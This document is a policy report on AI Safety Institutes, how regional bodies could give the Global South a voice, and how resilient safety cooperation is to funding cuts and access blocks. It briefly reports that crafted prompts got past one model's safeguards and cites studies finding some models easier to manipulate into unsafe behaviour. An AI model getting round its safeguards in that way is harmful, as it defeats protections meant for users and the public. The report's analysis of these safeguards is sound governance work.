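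*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a report from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, compares existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China. It finds that poor representation of the Global South in AI safety work can affect how well new institutes function and what partnerships they can form. This suggests that a country left out of the discussion can find it harder to build the institute that would get it invited. A regional body could help fairly cheaply by introducing a new team to experienced ones before the new team had produced much work.

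The report also warns that established institutes may be poor models to copy. Some governments have moved from safety towards promoting innovation, while countries in the Global South still face problems such as biased systems and users with little digital experience. A regional body that joined the Network and adopted its priorities could include those countries without addressing their problems.

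### Does anyone benefit?

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi at the New Delhi launch. When a pregnant woman's waters break, the local phrase for it translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water". A health chatbot that misinterprets the phrase might not warn her that she may need to go to a clinic at once.

Malawi belongs to the AU, so it is one of the 98 countries. But an AU seat would help this woman only after several other steps. Someone would have to collect phrases like this one and turn them into test questions, and a team would have to run the chatbot on them and ask Malawian midwives to judge the answers. Malawi's health ministry would then have to refuse to buy a system that failed. None of these steps requires a seat in the Network, though a seat could help spread the test to other countries.

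Tests in one language can also miss regional differences within it. Chenai Chair directs the African language hub of the research community Masakhane, which works on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 documented languages. Chair pointed out that the Kiswahili spoken in Nairobi differs greatly from that spoken in Mombasa, so a test in one city may not be enough even for Kenya.

Countries can also benefit without having any influence. At the same summit, developers of frontier models agreed to share data on how people use their systems and to work on measuring performance in many languages. If they keep those promises, Malawi will learn something useful even though it had no part in the Network. But what it learns will depend on what the companies choose to release. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the New Delhi audience that companies face "no penalty" for being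 unsafe.

### Who would really speak through a shared seat?

A country that hosts or pays for a regional body may end up controlling it. *Safer together* raised this concern about the Network, warning that a permanent secretariat could let its host country dominate the Network's priorities and put off other regions. Moving the secretariat from country to country would avoid this, but it would lose experience and contacts with each move.

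Dividing the jobs among several countries is probably a better answer. If Malaysia hosted ASEAN AI Safe, Vietnam chaired it and a committee from other countries chose what to test, Malaysia would have to persuade several governments to get its way. Laos has no say in the Network now, so even a little influence over a shared delegate could be an improvement, unless the delegate argued against Laos's interests while claiming its support. Laos should therefore have the right to correct the record in its own name.

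Such a right would also help when a common position hides a minority view. As in the example of ten states that disagree about native-speaker checks, a delegate to an advisory body can report the different opinions. Similarly, countries at the UN regularly support their group's statement and then add a few sentences of their own. In 2025, Kenya represented a group of 134 developing countries in the talks that led all 193 UN members to agree on a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, from Kenya's state broadcaster KBC, credits the country's diplomats with an important part in that agreement. KBC may be flattering them, but the talks at least show that a very large group can negotiate through one member.

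Regional representation does less for minorities within a country. Myanmar's junta is unlikely to ask for better safeguards in Karen, the language of people it has fought for decades. An accurate report of 11 governments' views would still omit that request, so a regional body also needs evidence from people outside government.

Governments could easily shut those people out. The Network's members met industry leaders and AISI's guests from civil society in Seoul in July 2026, but a body made up of ministries might invite nobody. The Centre for Communication Governance wants civil society and other groups to have a meaningful part in running institutes, and *Safer together* called for a place for civil society in the Network. A regional body could accept written evidence from anyone and let independent experts choose its observers. It should not copy the UN, where a committee of governments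 decides which organisations to admit and has kept some human rights groups waiting for years. With independent selection, a regional body might even help activists who could not safely approach their own ministry. Governments that jail their critics would probably object to independent selection, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, one of them could block it there.

Larger countries worry most that a shared seat could become an excuse to refuse them their own. Members of the Network could tell Indonesia or Nigeria that its region already had a delegate, much as the EU's seat may have made it easier to leave out Germany and Italy. This risk matters much less to Tuvalu, which will never have an institute.

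The UN climate convention offers a good solution. The EU and each of its member states belong to it. On matters within its powers, the EU casts as many votes as it has member states in the convention, but it cannot vote if any of them votes separately. This lets countries keep their own membership without being counted twice. The Network would need only a short rule that a regional seat does not affect a country's own application. Current members could still turn Nigeria down, but they would have to give a reason other than its regional seat.

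### Other routes to a voice

Countries outside the Network have several other places to go, and some of these are much more open than any regional seat would be.

| Route | Who belongs | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from every region | Reviews research but does not test models |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | None; governments and others exchange views |
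| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civil society organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America | Builds language tests, classifies harms and evaluates health tools |
| Singapore's proposed UN convention | Nobody yet; it would be open to all states | None yet; a new institution might set technical standards |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Training and joint research; no public programme of model testing |

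The UN covers the most countries. It also gave poorer countries a formal part in designing the panel and the dialogue. The 2024 Global Digital Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, called for the talks on their design to have two leaders, "one from a developed country and one from a developing country". But the panel's experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Even if all 40 came from different countries, more than 150 states would have no citizen on the panel.

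The panel's reports should help a ministry that lacks the staff to follow the research, and the dialogue is a suitable place to discuss subjects the Network has dropped, such as jobs and the environment. But Malawi would not learn from either whether a particular chatbot understands a woman in labour.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI comes closest to including the countries that are now left out. Its five founding organisations include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the South African group behind the African Agenda paper. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon and that independent groups can notice risks that laboratory tests miss. The network planned five projects for its first year: language benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments that buy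 AI, better evaluation methods, and tests of whether AI tools help doctors.

That is more practical testing work than ASEAN AI Safe or the Africa AI Council has announced. Aneja also said the network would have regional hubs, which Thigo had asked for because one network could not easily serve Africa's 54 countries. The network has no mandate from governments and cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model. But a regional body could give it official contacts and a route into the Network in exchange for tested questions and trained reviewers, and this would not require a treaty.

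Singapore's proposal is the most ambitious and the furthest from taking effect. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and for rules that give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money.

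A framework convention sets general principles and leaves the difficult obligations for later. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions under it took effect in 2005. A 13-year delay would be too long for AI safety. Still, the proposal is good news for small countries, because Singapore is already in the Network and is asking for a system that would also include others.

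China's organisation, WAICO, already exists. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including 13 African countries and seven of ASEAN's 11. China's Foreign Ministry reported in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* that WAICO had 38 members and that China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement. Of the 37 on SESEC's list, only Kenya also belongs to the Network. Eleven of the others, including Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, are among the 43 countries with no obvious region.

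WAICO directly covers about as many countries as the Network does when the EU's member states are counted, with almost no overlap. Each member joined as a state with its own seat. WAICO's decision-making council can admit other organisations as observers, so ASEAN or the AU could also attend.

It is unclear how much influence the smaller members will have. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will end up adopting standards led by China. The Slovak think tank CEIAS collected expert views in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to normalise its own approach to AI, which gives states more control and leaves less room for independent groups. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that WAICO's main purpose is to set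 rules. Blablová thinks members mostly want access to AI, and describes promises of training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

Both could be right, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models may adopt the safety practices that come with them without negotiation. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO tested the models it helped to spread, its members would benefit directly. A regional team could offer to run these tests, since many Chinese models are open-weight.

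In New Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras asked the growing number of AI safety networks to coordinate rather than compete. Indonesia, for example, now belongs to ASEAN AI Safe and WAICO and can attend the UN dialogue, and it may have to send the same few officials to all three. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports a warning from UN Secretary-General António Guterres that incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody. Those costs would affect small ministries first. The ministries could limit them by using the same test questions and local-language reviewers in every forum and sending one short report of the results to each.

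## Do regional bodies make AI safety cooperation harder to disrupt?

In 2024, *Safer together* predicted that early engagement with regional bodies would make AI governance resilient, but it did not explain how. Resilience here means that cooperation can continue when a member, funder or institute withdraws, closes or changes course. Since then, the American institute has changed course, an important American funder has closed, and the US government has temporarily cut off foreign users' access to two frontier models. These events suggest when a regional body would help.

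### How a regional body could help

A regional body with its own testers would give its members a second source of expertise. If Britain's institute closed, Southeast Asian governments could still ask a team in Kuala Lumpur whether a new model helped scammers. But the team would have to run tests itself, because British reports would stop coming.

Shared ownership could also protect AI safety work from domestic politics. A newly elected government can close its own national institute, but if it withdrew from a regional body, the body would usually lose only that member's money and support.

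Warnings might also travel faster. If a hospital in Ghana found that an AI agent was copying patient records, a regional office could tell every health ministry in West Africa that day, including those that had no contacts in Ghana. *Safer together* recommended that the Network prepare for such cases by agreeing on rules for emergency communication, data sharing and joint evaluations.

A small ministry that gets all its AI safety information from one foreign institute has no other source if the two governments quarrel. It probably can't maintain close relations with the institutes in London, Tokyo and Seoul at once, but a regional secretariat could.

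### The American institute changes course

The US institute was the Network's first chair. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned at the Network's launch that the institute's future was uncertain. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute, and Congress had not passed a law establishing it. By February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears of heavy job cuts there.

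On 3 June 2025 the U.S. commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would continue as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

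The larger change was to CAISI's international role. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments," help ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards, and assess the AI systems of America's adversaries.

This put the EU's AI Office in an awkward position, because it enforces rules on American companies and now shares a technical forum with a body whose duties include resisting foreign rules that Washington considers excessive. The two can still agree on technical questions, such as how many attempts a model should get at a task, but European officials have good reason to be careful about what they reveal about their investigations. Governments that relied on American advice should also get a second opinion when that advice affects American companies' interests.

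The Network's technical work continued. Singapore and Britain each led one part of the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, and Australia contributed to both through four research organisations and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December, before Britain took over as coordinator.

So the Network could keep working despite a change in its most powerful member, mainly because other members had people who could lead a test. This is good evidence for having several competent institutes, but a regional body makes cooperation harder to disrupt only if it becomes a competent institute itself.

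### What happened to the USAID pledge?

At the Network's launch, governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research, mostly on the risks of AI-generated images, sound and text. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main foreign aid agency. That was about a third of the total and the largest contribution for the year. It was the only contribution meant specifically for USAID's partner countries, where it would support training, research and the safe use of AI.

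Two months later, on 20 January 2025, Trump suspended foreign aid. The State Department then stopped work on most existing projects, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift*. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced the cancellation of 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that they included an AI system for detecting tuberculosis from coughs and a project with the Mozilla Foundation to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries.

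No public account of what happened to the $3.8 million had appeared by early December 2026. Probably little or none of it reached the intended countries, because USAID had pledged it for the fiscal year ending in September 2025, and the two months before the freeze were hardly enough to choose projects and sign contracts. The White House later asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion in unspent funds, much of it for foreign aid, and Congress passed a law making such cuts.

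Some of the pledge may have survived, because the State Department kept about 1,000 USAID programmes. It is hard to check which ones, because counts of the cancellations differ. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the government had ended 5,800 USAID awards, Rubio later spoke of 5,200 cancelled contracts, and the official list of savings showed only about 2,900.

A regional body that relied on this pledge would have lost its funding at the same time as the national projects around it. South Korea's promise of $1.8 million a year for four years came from its own budget, so the American freeze did not threaten it. A body with four equal funders could lose one and still pay most of its staff.

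### The EU loses access to Mythos

Europe had a similar problem with access to models. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 12 June, Lutnick put Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5 under export controls covering all foreign users, including those inside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

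Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* attributes the order to a demonstration that carefully written prompts could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration.

The private companies Cisco and Dragos, both early testers, kept access to a preview version of Mythos when the EU's ENISA lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Around the end of June, Fable returned to general use, and a small group of approved American organisations and Glasswing participants regained Mythos 5. ENISA had to wait until September (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*). Even then, it did not have the newer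 Mythos 5.1.

The EU is by far the strongest regional body in AI safety, yet it lost access when the US blocked Anthropic models, so weaker bodies could hardly expect to avoid such an interruption. The EU then publicly called for cooperation on frontier AI, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*. Its size gave this protest some weight, but there is no clear evidence that the protest brought access back sooner.

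Personal relationships may have helped more. Within a week, over 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed a letter against the restrictions. According to the German Marshall Fund, years of joint operations and intelligence sharing kept trust between European and American specialists strong. A new regional body could start building such trust by sending its testers to work in other institutes for a few months.

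### Why two channels may fail together

Suppose a government learns about AI risks through one channel, such as a foreign institute, that has a 20 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the government adds a second channel with the same chance of failure, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

But channels for cooperation often depend on the same thing, so one failure can disrupt several of them. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and paralysed financial firms, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes. These organisations had little in common except their supplier.

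Two AI safety channels could share a funder, a host country or a developer. If c is the chance that this shared support fails, and q is the chance that a channel fails for its own reasons when the support holds, then:

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q²

Each channel's total chance of failure is 20 per cent throughout the table, and only the part that comes from the shared support varies. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real institutes.

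| Chance that the shared support fails | Chance that both channels fail | Average time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 25 years |
| 5% | 7.4% | 14 years |
| 10% | 11.1% | 9 years |
| 15% | 15.3% | 6.5 years |
| 20% | 20% | 5 years |

If there is a 15 per cent chance that a common funder withdraws, the second channel reduces the risk only from 20 to 15.3 per cent. Sharing a funder therefore removes about 70 per cent of the second channel's benefit. A third channel with the same funder would hardly help, because the risk would still be just over 15 per cent. The government would do much better to find a different funder for the second channel.

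The same reasoning applies to developers. In September 2026 Britain's institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release but did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Working with a second American developer helps a tester when one company withholds a model, but not when the US government intervenes with both. The White House's request to delay British testing that month covered both companies.

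Open-weight models offer more protection, because nobody can switch off a copy that a team has already downloaded. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and are not subject to American export controls. A regional team could keep several open-weight models from different countries on its own computers, though it would need to check them for security problems.

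### How a regional body could make things worse

A regional body can be an extra step in a single channel rather than a second channel. If Laos can get test results only when ASEAN AI Safe passes on a request and Singapore's institute runs the test, both bodies have to work. With the same illustrative 20 per cent chance of failure for each, the chance that Laos gets no results is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Laos would be better off if it could also contact Singapore's institute directly.

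A shared body can also become a single point of failure. If ten countries each had a separate channel with a 20 per cent chance of failing each year, an average of two would lose theirs annually, and they could ask the other eight for help. If all ten relied on one regional body with the same chance of failure, the average would still be two, but all ten would lose their channel at once in about one year out of five. Joining would still help a country that has no channel today, but a country that gave up a working relationship to join would be worse off.

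In 2018, six of the 12 members of the Union of South American Nations suspended their participation after a long dispute over who should lead it. The union's health institute in Rio de Janeiro closed the following year, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. Sharing the institute among 12 countries did not protect it because so many of them lost interest at once.

Under a consensus rule, one government can shut down work already under way. Russia, one of 57 participating states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, used its veto in 2022 to end the organization's mission monitoring the conflict in eastern Ukraine. An AI body with the same rule could lose its budget or its permission to test if one government disliked a result.

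Requiring consensus can also delay a warning. The German Marshall Fund argues that existing multilateral export control groups cannot keep up with AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. If a regional secretariat needed 11 approvals before reporting an attack, it would be better for engineers in the affected countries to call each other directly.

### Where should the secretariat be?

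*Safer together* compared three ways to provide a secretariat for the Network, and regional bodies have much the same choice.

| Model | Main advantages | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, as in the G7 | Members share the work and influence, and each host brings its own expertise | Priorities drift, and knowledge disappears at each handover |
| Fixed in one country | Stable leadership, long-term planning and established local contacts | The host may dominate, and other countries may lose trust |
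| Hosted by an international organisation | Legal immunity, broad contacts and contributions based on national income | Slow procedures, less attention to frontier risks and difficult cooperation with companies |

A rotating secretariat limits the damage that any one government can do, because its turn as host will end. But if each turn lasts a year, an emergency may come while the new staff are still learning whom to contact. A fixed secretariat avoids this problem, but if its host government changes policy, no other host is ready to take over. ASEAN AI Safe is to have a fixed home in Kuala Lumpur but has not opened yet.

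An international host can be disrupted if it depends on one funder, even though it does not belong to one country. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation had to cut its budget and staff. An AI secretariat inside such a body might lose staff because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network combine permanent and rotating posts. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would hold the permanent posts, and one to three other members would rotate through the rest. Those two countries were already doing the work informally and paying for it themselves. If the Network had adopted the proposal, one of the permanent posts would have been held by an institute whose purpose changed within seven months.

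A small permanent staff with a rotating chair seems the best compromise for a regional body. The staff could keep the records and contacts when the chair changes, and a backup office in a second country could hold a complete copy of the files and be ready to take over. The backup office would cost little if an existing national agency provided it.

### Preparing for a failure

A regional body would be harder to disrupt if it had several funders instead of one large donor, especially if no government paid more than about a quarter of the budget. The Network's 2024 research pledges came from several governments and charities, so USAID's closure did not end them all. A reserve worth six months of salaries would give the body time to replace a funder that withdrew.

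Every country should keep its own contact point, so that it is not isolated if the regional secretariat closes. The EU has tried this with the AI Act, although most member states were slow to report theirs. Health ministries have more experience, because the International Health Regulations require each state to have an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any hour. Naming an office is easy, but it also needs staff who answer calls and know whom to contact next.

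Direct emergency channels are the most important safeguard against a slow or blocked regional body. A member should be able to warn all the others at once, with a copy to the secretariat, without asking for permission. The regional body can then help check the warning and correct it if necessary. Sending warnings before they are checked creates a risk of false alarms, so the first message should make clear what the sender knows and what is still a guess.

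Governments have had dedicated channels for warning each other of nuclear accidents since the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl in 1986. AI has no equivalent that covers most countries. In October 2026 The Future Society was still calling for dedicated channels for governments to share warnings and methods of preventing crises. Governments share the most sensitive information through older alliances, as when the United States briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

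Regions can build on institutions they already have. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) found in its case studies that governments handle crises best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. ASEAN, for example, opened a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore in 2024. The team could pass on warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks before AI Safe opens and remain a second channel for them afterwards.

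Members would also need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a warning. Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange their "if-then" plans, including how they would decide to act. For example, ten governments might agree that if two of them confirm that an AI agent is attacking hospitals, all ten will alert their hospitals within an hour. Mengesha expects too little investment in this preparation, because those who pay for it share the benefit with everyone else.

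A yearly exercise would be a cheap way to check these arrangements. The organisers could switch off the secretariat's phones on a Sunday, send governments a mock warning, and count how many reply within an hour.
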